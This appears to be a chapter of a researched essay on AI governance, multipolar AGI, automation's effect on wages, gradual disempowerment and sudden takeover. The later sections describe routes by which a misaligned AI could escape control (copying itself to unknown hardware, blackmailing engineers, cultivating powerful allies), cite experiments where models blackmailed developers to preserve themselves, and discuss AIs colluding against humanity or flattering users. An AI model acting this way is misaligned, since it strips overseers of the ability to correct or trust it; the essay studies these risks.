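Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In Washington in September, they agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it wasn't clear which incidents would qualify. By mid-November the governments still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

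The United States and China use different names for the subject of their dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House announced a dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for all AI, while the Chinese announcement referred to AI. A treaty limiting superintelligence would need to define it much more narrowly than Trump does.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, and Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on security risks and keep AI under human control. The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that the leaders had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement.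 Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how this would work.

In the same week, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that competition wouldn't affect the military understanding. He also called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which is how a government would talk if it thought it was ahead in a prisoner's dilemma.

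Any country that was behind in AI would be likely to make appeals like Xi's, so they reveal little about what Chinese leaders believe. Writing for a domestic audience is better evidence. In November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal published an essay, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warned that leading models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (LessWrong, November 2026) quotes Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who called this the strongest language on existential risk in a Chinese outlet of such authority. One essay doesn't establish policy, but if senior officials share its view of the risk, China's incentives may be closer to those of a stag hunt than American negotiators assume.

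### Agreements among other countries

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said in September that isolated and unverifiable voluntary pauses would not solve the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, he asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. The next day he told the Security Council that this work should include common methods for evaluating and verifying risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The Council can pass resolutions that bind every member state, but the United States and China can each veto them.

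Poorer countries put more weight on access to chips. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants in Barbados wanted frontier models kept under human control, but also proposed shared regional pools of chips. These countries might reject an agreement that only imposed restrictions. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would give its members supervised access to chips, which could be a reason to join.

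Britain has proposed a "Manchester Compact" for its 2027 G20 presidency. According to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, have already signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) reports that the signatories promise to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

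| Initiative | Position in early December 2026 | Does it bind anyone? | How others could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China incident channel | Agreed in September, with few public details | No published binding terms | No published method |
| US–China understanding on military AI | Announced in November | No published binding terms | No published method |
| UN framework | Guterres wants it within a year | No, it doesn't exist yet | Independent oversight, if states agree |
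| Manchester Compact | A British proposal for 2027 | No, it doesn't exist yet | Independent checks, if states agree |
| Paris Call | Signed on 9 November | No | Outside testing "where appropriate" |

The American chip restrictions do bind companies, but they are one country's attempt to stay ahead rather than an agreement to hold back. China's economic planning agency said in November that it would speed up AI legislation, which would also bind companies in China, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (November 2026).

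Even if every country joined all five initiatives and kept every promise, AI could advance as fast as before, because none of the initiatives yet limits training, research or computing power. They might help most by changing what governments believe about the risk. If both governments learned about a serious accident and understood it in the same way, they could become worried enough to turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. But a government that reported an accident in detail would also reveal how capable its models were, so it might leave out the facts its rival most needed to know.

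## Could control of AGI stay spread among many?

If agreements between states fail and nobody gains a decisive lead, many actors could end up with AGI of similar strength. Supporters think this would protect everyone from a global dictator and from a single misaligned AI. Others expect this situation to end quickly, or to put terrible weapons in too many hands. The two groups often have different scenarios in mind, because "many" can mean a handful of governments or half the people on Earth.

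### Several states, several companies or nearly everyone

| Who holds AGI | What has to be true | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Several states | AGI stays expensive, and no state gets far ahead | War |
| Several companies | Developers stay close together, and no government takes them over | Competitors neglect safety to keep up |
| Nearly everyone | AGI becomes cheap, or its weights spread | Terrorism, crime and accidents |

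In Cold War 2, one of the RAND scenarios, AGI still requires vast data centres, so only large companies and states can build it. The United States loses its edge as China roughly matches its economic and military power. Each country tries to keep research and chips from the other and to make third countries dependent on its own AGI. Neither dares to slow down, and automated drones, submarines and cyber weapons make an accidental clash around Taiwan more likely. Pavel and colleagues suggest that more openness about AI development and unofficial meetings between experts could lower that risk.

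The Multilateral Coalition of Democracies scenario begins with companies and laboratories in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all building AGI. Military defence keeps pace with attack, and cheap AI tools help ordinary organisations resist hackers. But the United States and its allies keep advanced chips and data from their rivals, and the gap between the two sides widens. The scenario depends on the allies staying united, on American firms adopting AGI quickly and on developers solving alignment. Pavel and colleagues aren't sure a technical lead would bring much advantage, since a country close behind might get most of the benefits. If it did, Chinese leaders might see little difference between this world and one with a dominant first mover.

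In the Wild Frontier scenario, export controls fail and new producers learn to make advanced chips. Powerful models spread because developers publish them, thieves steal them or AGI turns out to be cheap to build. Companies, criminals and political radicals use them. Some developers take big risks and train superintelligence, and AGIs take on tasks too complicated for anyone to check, so accidents damage critical infrastructure. Governments face all these problems at once and lose power to smaller actors. Pavel and colleagues recall the 1960s, when China's first nuclear test made it seem possible that many more countries would soon have the bomb. Few did, but AI models could spread more easily because they are files that anyone can copy, while bombs need scarce materials.

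The number of people or governments that control AGI matters even if most of them are harmless. If ten governments have AGI, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance per year of trying to cause a catastrophe with it, there will be about one attempt a century. If a million people have AGI, and each has a one-in-100,000 chance per year, there will be about ten attempts a year. Defences that stop 99% of those would still let about one through every decade. An individual's attempt would probably be weaker than a government's, but the defences would still have to be very good.

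### Why one AI might not win

For control to stay spread among many, developers have to remain close in capability, and many of them need enough computing power to run and improve their AI. Defences have to keep pace with attacks, and nobody must gain the power to buy, absorb or conquer the rest. Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold. For example, a country with an excellent model but no chips would depend on whoever rented it computing power.

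One argument for expecting many AIs of similar power is that a would-be ruler would have little time to turn its lead into control. Hacking into rival laboratories might be quick enough, but winning elections or buying most of the world's chips would probably take years.

A leading AI's rivals can also join forces. Suppose the leader controls 40% of the world's usable resources and five others control 12% each. The leader can beat any one of them but not all five together. If all six grow at the same rate, the five can contain the leader indefinitely. If the leader's resources double every six months and theirs double every year, it overtakes their combined total after about seven months. AIs that recognised the threat might form an alliance in that time, but governments might not.

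A world with many AIs would also give people more than one chance to get alignment right, whereas a single dominant AI would have to be aligned correctly the first time. Hardly anyone foresaw today's language models, and developers made them reasonably well behaved by correcting the faults of earlier ones. Among many AIs, the well-behaved ones could contain a rogue, much as most societies survive some crime. This fails if attack is so much easier than defence that the others cannot contain even one rogue. But whatever stops a misaligned AI from taking over would also stop a well-aligned one from disarming its dangerous rivals.

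### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, wants to make defence easier relative to attack by speeding up defensive technologies more than others. He calls this approach d/acc, for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. In *d/acc* (2025), he argues that free societies do best where defence is easy. He expects easy attack to lead to a period of general conflict and then rule by the strongest.

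He rejects three simpler philosophies. He argues that spreading technology without favouring defence leaves a constant risk of catastrophe, or of a "protector" who takes over for good. Central control makes the centre itself dangerous. Holding all technology back delays its benefits and rewards whoever cheats. He wants technologies that protect people whether or not good people are in charge.

| Threat | Technologies to speed up | Why they need no central authority |
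|---|---|---|
| Engineered disease | Air filters, germ-killing ultraviolet lamps, pocket virus testers, vaccines with public recipes | Each building can clean its own air, and ordinary medical facilities can make the vaccine |
| Hacking | AI that finds bugs, mathematical proofs that code is correct, hardware that buyers can verify | Developers remove flaws before release |
| Manipulation | AI on a person's own device, public fact-checking, prediction markets | Each person has a loyal adviser |
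| Loss of supplies | Solar panels, batteries, local manufacturing | A town can keep going when national networks fail |

Buterin illustrates this with an imaginary pandemic in 2042. A day after scientists sequence the new virus's genome, owners of pocket air testers can download an update that detects it. Medical facilities can make a vaccine from public instructions within weeks. About 60% of people wear a mask when their tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected. Together with heavy air filtering, these precautions end the outbreak in two months. Cryptography lets people share their testers' readings without revealing who they are.

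Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) replies to a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a superintelligent AI kills nearly everyone in 2030 with a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons. Buterin guesses that better air quality could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, instant warnings to infected people by 3, and a stronger immune response by 1.5. Multiplied together, these would cut the spread by a factor of 18, which he thinks would stop even measles.

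That result depends on almost everybody having the protection. A person with measles infects about 15 others in a population without immunity. If the measures cover a share c of the occasions on which people infect one another, the average falls to

15 × [(1 − c) + c/18].

This drops below 1, and the outbreak shrinks, only when c exceeds about 99%. For a disease with a starting value of 3, the measures need to cover 71%. The measures would be very useful against a moderately infectious disease, but an attacker could choose a highly infectious one.

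Buterin is more optimistic about computer security than most experts in the field, as he acknowledges. An attacker with the only superhuman bug finder would do great damage for a while, but if everyone has one, developers can use it to fix their code before attackers see it. He expects bugs to survive mainly in unimportant software and in cases where people can't specify exactly what they want. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in cryptography expose another gap, because a proof that a program carries out an encryption method correctly doesn't show that the method is hard to break.

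He would protect people from manipulation by giving them an AI that checks what they read and is almost as clever as the one trying to persuade them. If time is short, politicians, officials and programmers could get this protection first.

Defences that anyone can copy are hard to sell at a profit, so Buterin wants new ways to fund them as public goods. He also suggests making the owners of hacked equipment liable if an AI uses it to cause a catastrophe, which would give them a strong reason to secure it. 80,000 Hours reports that his original essay inspired a programme launched by Entrepreneur First, a start-up incubator.

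If AGI comes too soon for all this, Buterin would consider a brake on computing power. Industrial AI chips would need weekly approval from three international bodies, and withholding it could cut the world's computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Any one of the three could stop all these chips at once, a degree of central control that conflicts with Buterin's decentralised philosophy. Buterin regards the brake as temporary, since what needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later.

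The Foresight Institute tried to make these ideas concrete in its d/acc Pathway, the companion to its Tool AI scenario. Petrini and Erkers imagine a future up to 2035 in which better coordination tools drive progress in science, government and infrastructure. They consulted Buterin, the economist Glen Weyl and people who work on vaccines, privacy and open-source machinery. Many of them have spent years building such technologies, so the scenario is better evidence of what supporters hope for than of what is likely. The institute presents it as a starting point for criticism rather than a prediction, and worked with the forecasting site Metaculus on questions about its milestones.

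### Whether defence can keep up

Defensive acceleration (d/acc) requires defence to keep ahead of attack in every field that matters, and Barnett and Scher doubt that it can. Their main example is biological weapons, which they expect to be much easier to make than to stop. Threats of retaliation won't deter a suicidal terrorist, so the defences themselves have to work. Barnett and Scher would add controls on the supply of dangerous materials, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA, but these need a stronger government than most supporters of d/acc want.

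Buterin replies that defences don't have to be perfect. An AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose, so a good chance of partial failure might deter it from attacking. This is a reasonable answer to the ending of *AI 2027*, but not to the point about terrorists, who may be satisfied with partial success. Cleaner air would still save many of their victims. Buterin also concedes that his biological measures don't cover killer drones the size of mosquitoes, or "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of normal biological molecules.

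The other disagreement is about how much a lead matters. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can cover the countryside with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit filters and sensors in people's buildings. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, accepts that a friendly rival could do this. But he expects companies to have merged by then, and thinks a six-month lead would probably be too large to overcome. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier and at least one had an aligned AI. He doubts that any of them would, because he expects the extra work on alignment to take more than three months.

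Davidson answers in the same discussion that a takeover and the building of physical defences would both take years, so a six-month lead matters little. That is true of an attack that needs an army of robots, but not of one that uses a pathogen. Suppose an attacker six months ahead needs three months to make a pathogen, and defenders need three years to install filters once they have an equally good AI. By the formula used earlier for weapons and countermeasures, people would be exposed for 6 + 36 − 3 = 39 months, so filters have to be in place before the dangerous AI exists.

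Buterin would agree, but the preparation isn't going well. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience argues in an interview with Wiblin that AI is already crossing critical thresholds in biology and that too little is invested in defensive technology. The US government's proposed 2026 budget would have cut funding for the agency that develops medical countermeasures by about 36%. Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a smaller example in a comment on Kokotajlo's post, noting that chatbots have apparently drawn some people into psychosis and that nobody had built an AI beforehand to talk them out of it.

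### Open-weight models

Open-weight models are the most direct way to spread AI. A hospital or a small country can run one without needing a foreign company's permission or risking being cut off. Buterin thinks hostility to such models has become riskier, because defence is hopeless precisely in worlds where one actor gets far ahead of everyone else. Kokotajlo agrees on this point, though he disputes much of the rest of Buterin's argument. Buterin doesn't conclude, however, that publishing the most advanced AI makes it good to speed up its development.

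A company that sells access to its model can watch for misuse and block a customer, but it can't do either once it publishes the model and people run it on their own machines. Users can also retrain a published model to ignore its restrictions. Barnett and Scher list whether developers could make models that resist such retraining among the questions researchers still have to answer.

Open models may help attackers more than they help maintain a balance of power. A country that wants to hold off the leader needs AI about as good as the leader's, so a model nine months behind could be inadequate. The same model could be sufficient for a terrorist, who needs it to be good enough for only one task. According to Pavel and colleagues, OpenAI said in April 2025 that its models were close to being able to help novices make known biological threats. At a nine-month lag, open models would have reached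 a similar general level early in 2026, although developers can try to leave out dangerous knowledge.

The same lag can help defenders who get the strongest closed models first. Nine months is long enough to find and fix many software flaws, but far too short to refit the world's buildings. This is a reason to publish models with strong hacking skills only after a delay, and to be much more careful with models that are good at biology.

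### How the spread could end

Large developers have an advantage because they can spread the cost of training a model over more customers. If a leading model costs $10 billion to train, a company with a billion customers pays $10 per customer, while one with ten million pays $1,000. But human organisations become harder to manage as they grow, which helps smaller rivals survive. Bostrom suggests in *Superintelligence* (2014) that this limit might not apply to AI, because thousands of copies of one system could share the same goals and avoid office politics.

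If progress stalled, small developers would have a better chance. In the Plateau scenario from the Centre for Future Generations, American investment dries up, and Europeans build on open-source work to make small, cheap models that run locally in many languages. But these models fall short of AGI, so the scenario shows only that weaker AI can spread.

Most of the world's advanced AI chips come from Taiwan, and no town can make its own. A hundred laboratories that rely on the same few suppliers are independent only as long as those suppliers keep selling and their governments let them. Pavel and colleagues point out that the United States can't control the supply alone, because much of the industry is in allied countries. This gives some protection against an American monopoly, but very little against a joint decision by the allies to restrict sales.

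Developers may also combine. In the ending of *AI 2027* in which America slows down, its AI companies merge. Competition law might prevent an ordinary takeover, but a government that feared China could arrange one. Alliances formed to contain a leader can also divide the world into two blocs, much like Cold War 2. Barnett and Scher add that power could be unfairly distributed even with many developers, since AI could make wealth very unequal and a ruthless actor could use extortion.

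AIs with separate owners might still join forces. In a comment on Kokotajlo's post, Lukas Finnveden argues that several misaligned superintelligences, with no aligned one to oppose them, would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. Another commenter suggests that one of them might do better by siding with people. If three AIs would each get a third of the future by cooperating, and people offered one of them 80% to change sides, it should accept even if that halved its chance of winning. But the AI would have to believe the offer, and people would have no way to make it keep its word.

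Abram Demski doubts that even thousands of AI companies would produce truly independent AIs, because the companies would use similar training methods and data. The problem would be worse if they all built on the same few open-weight models. A flaw or hidden loyalty in one of these models would then appear in every system built on it, however many people owned copies.

### What competition could wear away

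In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom worries about a balance of power that does last. Digital minds are easy to copy, so their numbers could grow until each earned barely enough to pay for its own hardware. Those that spent anything on play, art or friendship would be outcompeted by those that only worked. Humans evolved a taste for such things in conditions that may never return, and future competition may not reward them. If minds turned out to work more efficiently without consciousness, competition might remove that too. The result would be what Bostrom calls a "Disneyland without children", a rich and complex civilisation with nobody to enjoy it.

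This could happen without violence. For example, two AIs might start with equal resources. One reinvests everything and grows by 10% a year, while the other spends half its surplus on things that people value and grows by 5%. After 50 years, the first has about ten times as much as the second.

The second AI is still 11 times richer than when it started, so a shrinking share needn't make it poor. It is in danger only if its rival can use its greater strength to take what the second AI has, so the balance between attack and defence matters here too. Good defences might let a generous AI, or a community that prefers a slower life, survive beside much larger neighbours.

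A tax or rule that bound every AI equally could also protect what people value, since nobody would fall behind by obeying it. But it would have to be enforced against even the strongest AIs, and Bostrom notes that a treaty among many powers could itself produce a singleton if it were enforced well enough.

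## How could humans become obsolete?

If competition put AIs at a disadvantage for using any resources on play or friendship, it would disadvantage people even more, because they also need food and sleep. Humans could become obsolete in three stages, and people arguing about obsolescence often skip the second.

| Stage | What it would look like | What could lead to the next stage | What could stop it there |
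|---|---|---|---|
| The economy no longer needs human labour | AI and robots do almost every job more cheaply than people | Organisations that let AI decide beat those that wait for a person | Laws that reserve some decisions for people |
| Institutions no longer need human decisions | Ministers and directors approve whatever their AI recommends | People lose the knowledge, money or allies they would need to say no | Owners and voters who can still overrule an AI that obeys them |
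| Humans no longer hold power | Nobody can change what the AI systems do | | |

The first stage doesn't have to lead to the last. For example, no employer needs a pensioner's work, but she can still own her home, vote and spend her pension as she likes. The stages could also happen in a different order, since a misaligned AI might seize power while people still did most jobs.

### How the price of AI caps a wage

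Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, sets out the economics. He assumes that AI can do all valuable work if it has enough compute. The amount of a given kind of work that gets done is then

X = L + Q/α,

where L is hours of human labour, Q is compute, and α is the compute that replaces one hour of labour. Because the two terms add, an employer can swap one for the other, and won't pay a worker more per hour than α times the price of compute.

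Suppose a claims assessor at an insurance company earns $30 an hour, and an AI would need $60 of compute to do the same work, plus $3 for the insurer to check it. The assessor is cheaper for now. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, on tests of mathematics, science and games. If the compute for the assessor's work became cheaper at that rate, using the AI would cost less than employing her in under four months, even with the checking.

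| Time | Compute for an hour's work | Checking | Most the insurer would pay her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $60.00 | $3.00 | $63.00 |
| After 1 year | $4.62 | $3.00 | $7.62 |
| After 2 years | $0.36 | $3.00 | $3.36 |

By the second year nearly all the cost comes from the checking, so the cap depends on whether AI can do that too.

The price of compute in this calculation is what other users would pay for it, and a chip shortage could keep it high. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once. If each agent worked around the clock at a person's pace, they would together work as many hours as roughly 140 to 720 million full-time employees, compared with about 3.5 billion workers in the world. Companies would use the agents first where they saved the most money, so lawyers might lose their jobs before receptionists. With efficient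 open models, though, the same memory could run billions of agents.

Restrepo concludes that total wages end up higher than before AGI, while labour's share of income falls towards zero. A group of workers could always set up a "no-AGI zone" and produce what they used to, so wages don't fall below their old level. Labour's share shrinks because compute keeps growing and the number of workers doesn't. In his model, that share can't exceed the workers' fraction of all computing power, human and machine. He puts a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and all the world's computers at about 10²¹. Using the lower figure for brains, four billion workers would still have 40,000 times as much computing power as the machines. If the machines ever had 99 times as much as the workers, labour would get at most 1% of income. These figures are only rough, since brains and chips are hard to compare.

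The no-AGI zone would also need land, energy and minerals, and AI companies might outbid it for these. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if they are scarce, though he expects AI to increase the supply. Suppose output is proportional to labour^0.7 × land^0.3, and the amount of land is fixed. If AI multiplied the effective labour force by 1,000, the wage would fall to about an eighth of its old level (1,000^0.3 ≈ 8), unless AI also made the economy eight times as productive. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, add that Restrepo compares full automation with no automation at all. They think it is unclear whether workers would gain from a move from today's partly automated economy to full automation.

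In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Matthew Barnett guesses there is a one in three chance that within 20 years wages will fall too low to keep a person alive, and a two in three chance that they will within 100 years. People could still live on dividends, welfare or charity, so he isn't predicting starvation.

Wages may rise for a long time before they fall. The economist Anton Korinek, in his talk *The economics of transformative AI*, expects automation to raise wages up to some threshold and then make them collapse. If a job consists of ten one-hour tasks and AI does nine of them at almost no cost, the worker can finish ten times as many jobs in a day, and her pay can rise a great deal if customers want that much more of her work. Once AI can also do the tenth task, her wage can't exceed the cost of the AI. Restrepo thinks this final drop would be sudden if only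 a missing algorithm had kept AI from doing the work, and more gradual if the obstacle had been a shortage of chips.

### Why wages might hold up

Some tasks may stay out of reach. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) considers an economy in which output is

Y = A × (cognitive work)^(1−β) × (physical work)^β

and some essential physical task can't be automated at any price. Labour's share of income then settles at β instead of zero. With β = 0.3, workers would keep 30% of a growing total, and their wages would grow with the economy. But this protection lasts only until somebody builds a robot that can do the task. The formula also assumes that the economy goes on spending the same share of its income on physical work.

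People may also keep some jobs because customers prefer a human. In the interview *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, one candidate for what stays scarce is the "relational sector", where part of what people pay for is contact with another human. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whose struggles matter to spectators because the athletes are human. Restrepo doubts that this preference protects as many jobs as people think. He asks whether parents would refuse a far better AI doctor for their sick child because it lacked the human touch. Jobs in sport seem much safer than jobs in medicine. Even people who keep such jobs would be obsolete in the sense that the economy could grow without them.

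Automation could be slow even where it is possible. Thompson and colleagues cite an analysis of tasks that computer vision can already do, which found that human labour would stay cheaper for many of them for decades, even if the cost of automating them halved every year. The 13-fold annual fall reported by Epoch AI is much faster, but covers only the cost of running a model. A bakery that wanted a camera to inspect its loaves would also have to install the system and reorganise the work around it.

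People could also live well without wages if they owned enough capital. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to destroy wages but make most people much better off, because investments would return more and goods would be plentiful. They have an interest in this conclusion because they write for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, but the arithmetic supports it. If the economy grew tenfold and nearly all income went to the owners of compute, a public fund that owned a tenth of the compute could pay everyone today's average income.

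The problem is getting that tenth. Many people have no savings, and even those who are already rich might not get it. English aristocrats owned the land and had political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but most of the new wealth went to others. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource like land and sharing the income from it. Either would require governments to act on behalf of people whose work they no longer needed.

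### What the labour market showed in 2026

If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, pay should make up a falling share of national income, and output per hour should grow unusually fast. US figures for 2026 show only the first. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, December 2026) reports that pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, which puts 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. But *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, November 2026) reports that output per hour in non-farm businesses was only 2.1% higher than a year before, an increase at the low end of the range for the past two years.

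The theory predicts the fall in labour's share of income, but the fall is weak evidence that AI is the cause. The share was falling slowly long before chatbots, and a boom in data centres can raise profits without replacing any workers. The unremarkable growth in output per hour suggests that AI hasn't yet replaced workers in most of the economy.

Call centres are a more direct test because chatbots do much the same work as their staff. Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, reports in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that worldwide call-centre employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of chatbots. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the workers who leave call-centre jobs find other work in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less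 pay.

The industry association in the Philippines, one of the industry's main centres, says however that contact centres and business process companies there added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to The Straits Times in *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (November 2026). The association has an incentive to sound confident, and its total includes companies that do other kinds of office work. Employers in rich countries may also be moving the remaining jobs to cheaper places, so Philippine employment could grow while the world total shrank. A worldwide fall of 5.3% in under three years is a real loss but far from a collapse. If Korinek is right about the threshold, these mild figures can't rule out a later collapse.

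### From advice to approval

Once AI can do the work, people may still decide what work it should do. In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre explains how they could lose that role too. A chief executive whose rivals use AGI to make faster and better decisions has to use it as well. The AI's advice keeps turning out to be good, until she does little except click "yes, go ahead". A general who faces an enemy with AI in its command system is under even more pressure to do the same.

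Speed alone could make a human manager's approval of AI decisions meaningless. If a company's AI proposes 10,000 decisions a day, a manager who works eight hours has less than three seconds for each. She could examine 1% of them for almost five minutes each, which might catch a common fault but would miss most rare ones.

Suppose two companies each ask their AI to make them as strong as possible by next year, and one adds the condition that its directors must stay in charge. The condition rules out some profitable plans, so the other company will tend to win. A law could protect the more careful company by requiring both to meet the condition. Governments already require a human judge or doctor for some decisions and could extend such rules, but enforcing them between rival states would be much harder.

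Aguirre admits that this is the more positive scenario, in which people hand over control because AI is so useful. But people can delegate decisions without losing control. Someone who gives her money to a good fund manager makes fewer decisions and may get more of what she wants, as long as she can fire the manager.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), first released in January 2025 as *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that people could lose that last safeguard without any AI trying to take it. In its account, institutions serve people partly because people can vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions depend on them. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can strike, emigrate or refuse orders, and companies need staff. Cultures need people too, since a belief that ruins its followers tends to disappear with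 them.

AI would weaken each of these ties, and a loss in one area would lead to losses in others. People who earned less would have less political influence, so governments would do less to protect their incomes. AI-made media could persuade people that all this was progress. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that these losses could become permanent and might even lead to extinction, and they say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to prevent this. Aligning each AI with its developer's intentions would not be enough, because the AI might serve a company or ministry that no longer had much reason to care about people.

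Carvalho supports the argument with history. Rich countries built welfare states partly to prevent revolutions by industrial workers, and their rulers needed healthy, educated populations. If robots did the work and the fighting, elites would have an incentive to undo public education and no incentive to pay for a basic income. People might also become obsolete sooner if they stopped learning difficult skills because AI made those skills seem pointless. Carvalho compares them to the samurai, whose skill with a sword could not protect their social position once conscripts had modern rifles. He considers this outcome unlikely too.

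Oil states provide a partial test, because their governments can get revenue from oil instead of their citizens' work. Many are undemocratic, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. It saves much of the oil money in a public fund. This suggests that good institutions can outlast the government's reliance on its citizens' work that helped to create them, at least for some decades and in a country that still needs workers for everything else.

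### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

The most thorough criticism is Davidson's *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, which accepts that most people could lose their influence but doubts that everyone would. If AI does all the work, the income still goes to its human owners. They can have AI invest for them, and governments can tax any income that AIs earn for themselves. AI may produce most of the culture, but people with money will decide what they want to watch and read. The few dozen people who run the leading states and companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and they would have every reason to prevent it. This still leaves the risk of an extreme concentration of power among humans. Davidson guesses that this risk and the risk of a catastrophe caused by misalignment are each ten times greater than the risk that all humans lose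 power even though alignment is solved.

Supporters of the argument reply that formal power isn't the same as real power. The British tax authority collects money in the King's name, but he has no say in how the government spends it. Property rights depend on the state choosing to enforce them, and this dependence matters more to people who can't go back to earning a wage. Culture shapes what people want, so consumers who grow up on AI-made media may not be an independent check on it. Leaders often serve their institutions more than they direct them. A president who refused to let AI run the army might lose office to a rival who promised to allow it.

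The example of the monarchy also supports the opposite view, because English kings fought to keep their power. Parliament's supporters executed one and overthrew another, and a French king's execution helped persuade later monarchs to give way. If human rulers fought as hard, the change wouldn't be gradual.

Davidson also argues that people would have time to notice a slow problem and use AI to solve it. He finds one version more plausible, in which perhaps twenty companies sell AIs that don't seek power but flatter their users and play down long-term risks. Customers prefer these AIs to truthful ones, and come to believe that letting AIs pursue their own projects is harmless or even admirable. The sensible minority build fewer AI companies and own a smaller share of the economy each year. This scenario requires AI to stay slightly misaligned for a long time. Davidson suspects that AI would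 instead become either much better aligned, by helping with alignment research, or much worse.

His distinction between most people and everyone matters for forecasting, but it would make little difference to most people. If a few hundred owners of AI kept their power while eight billion people lost theirs, nearly everybody would still live in the world that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

The philosopher Petr Jedlička argues in *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) that gradual scenarios include plenty of feedback that makes the danger worse but none that reduces it, such as public resistance. People act on what they expect as well as on what has happened. Depositors who expect a sound bank to fail, for example, can ruin it by withdrawing their money. Jedlička proposes the term "social singularity" for an upheaval caused by people expecting powerful AI, which could happen before the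 AI arrives. The lawsuits, bills and employees' letters of 2026 support his point that people resist. But a general strike works only while the economy needs the strikers, so resistance would have to succeed before the first stage was complete.

### Sudden takeover

The extinction doctrine includes gradual loss of control, but its best-known scenario is much faster. A misaligned superintelligence behaves well until people can no longer stop it, then seizes power. According to Amadori and colleagues, more energy and hardware would help an AI achieve most goals it might have, so it would eventually take resources that people need to live. Even an AI that hated nobody would end farming if it covered the land with data centres and power stations.

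Amadori and colleagues list several ways AI might escape control. It could copy itself to hardware its developers don't know about, blackmail an engineer, make itself indispensable to a few powerful people, or win public sympathy by seeming human. They cite experiments in which models hacked or blackmailed their developers to preserve themselves. The experimenters set up these situations, and the models were too weak to have succeeded outside them.

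| | Gradual disempowerment | Sudden takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Does an AI have to seek power? | No | Yes |
| Time it takes | Years or decades | Possibly days, after a long deception |
| Warning | Visible trends that people may misread | Perhaps none |
| Would alignment prevent it? | Only in part, if AIs serve institutions that neglect people | Yes, if it worked on every sufficiently powerful AI |

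Automation can make a sudden AI takeover more dangerous, even if it doesn't change the AI's goals. An AI that killed everyone today would soon lose its electricity, because people still run the power stations, mines and chip factories. Replacing those people with robots would remove a practical reason for a misaligned AI to wait.

The replacement doctrine holds that the process stops at the first stage and people keep control. Its supporters can accept that wages may fall, but they have to explain why people who contribute nothing to production would keep control of the AI and of those who own production. Their best answer is probably that automation would be slow, giving voters time to secure a share of the income while governments still needed their work.

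### Would it be bad if AI succeeded us?

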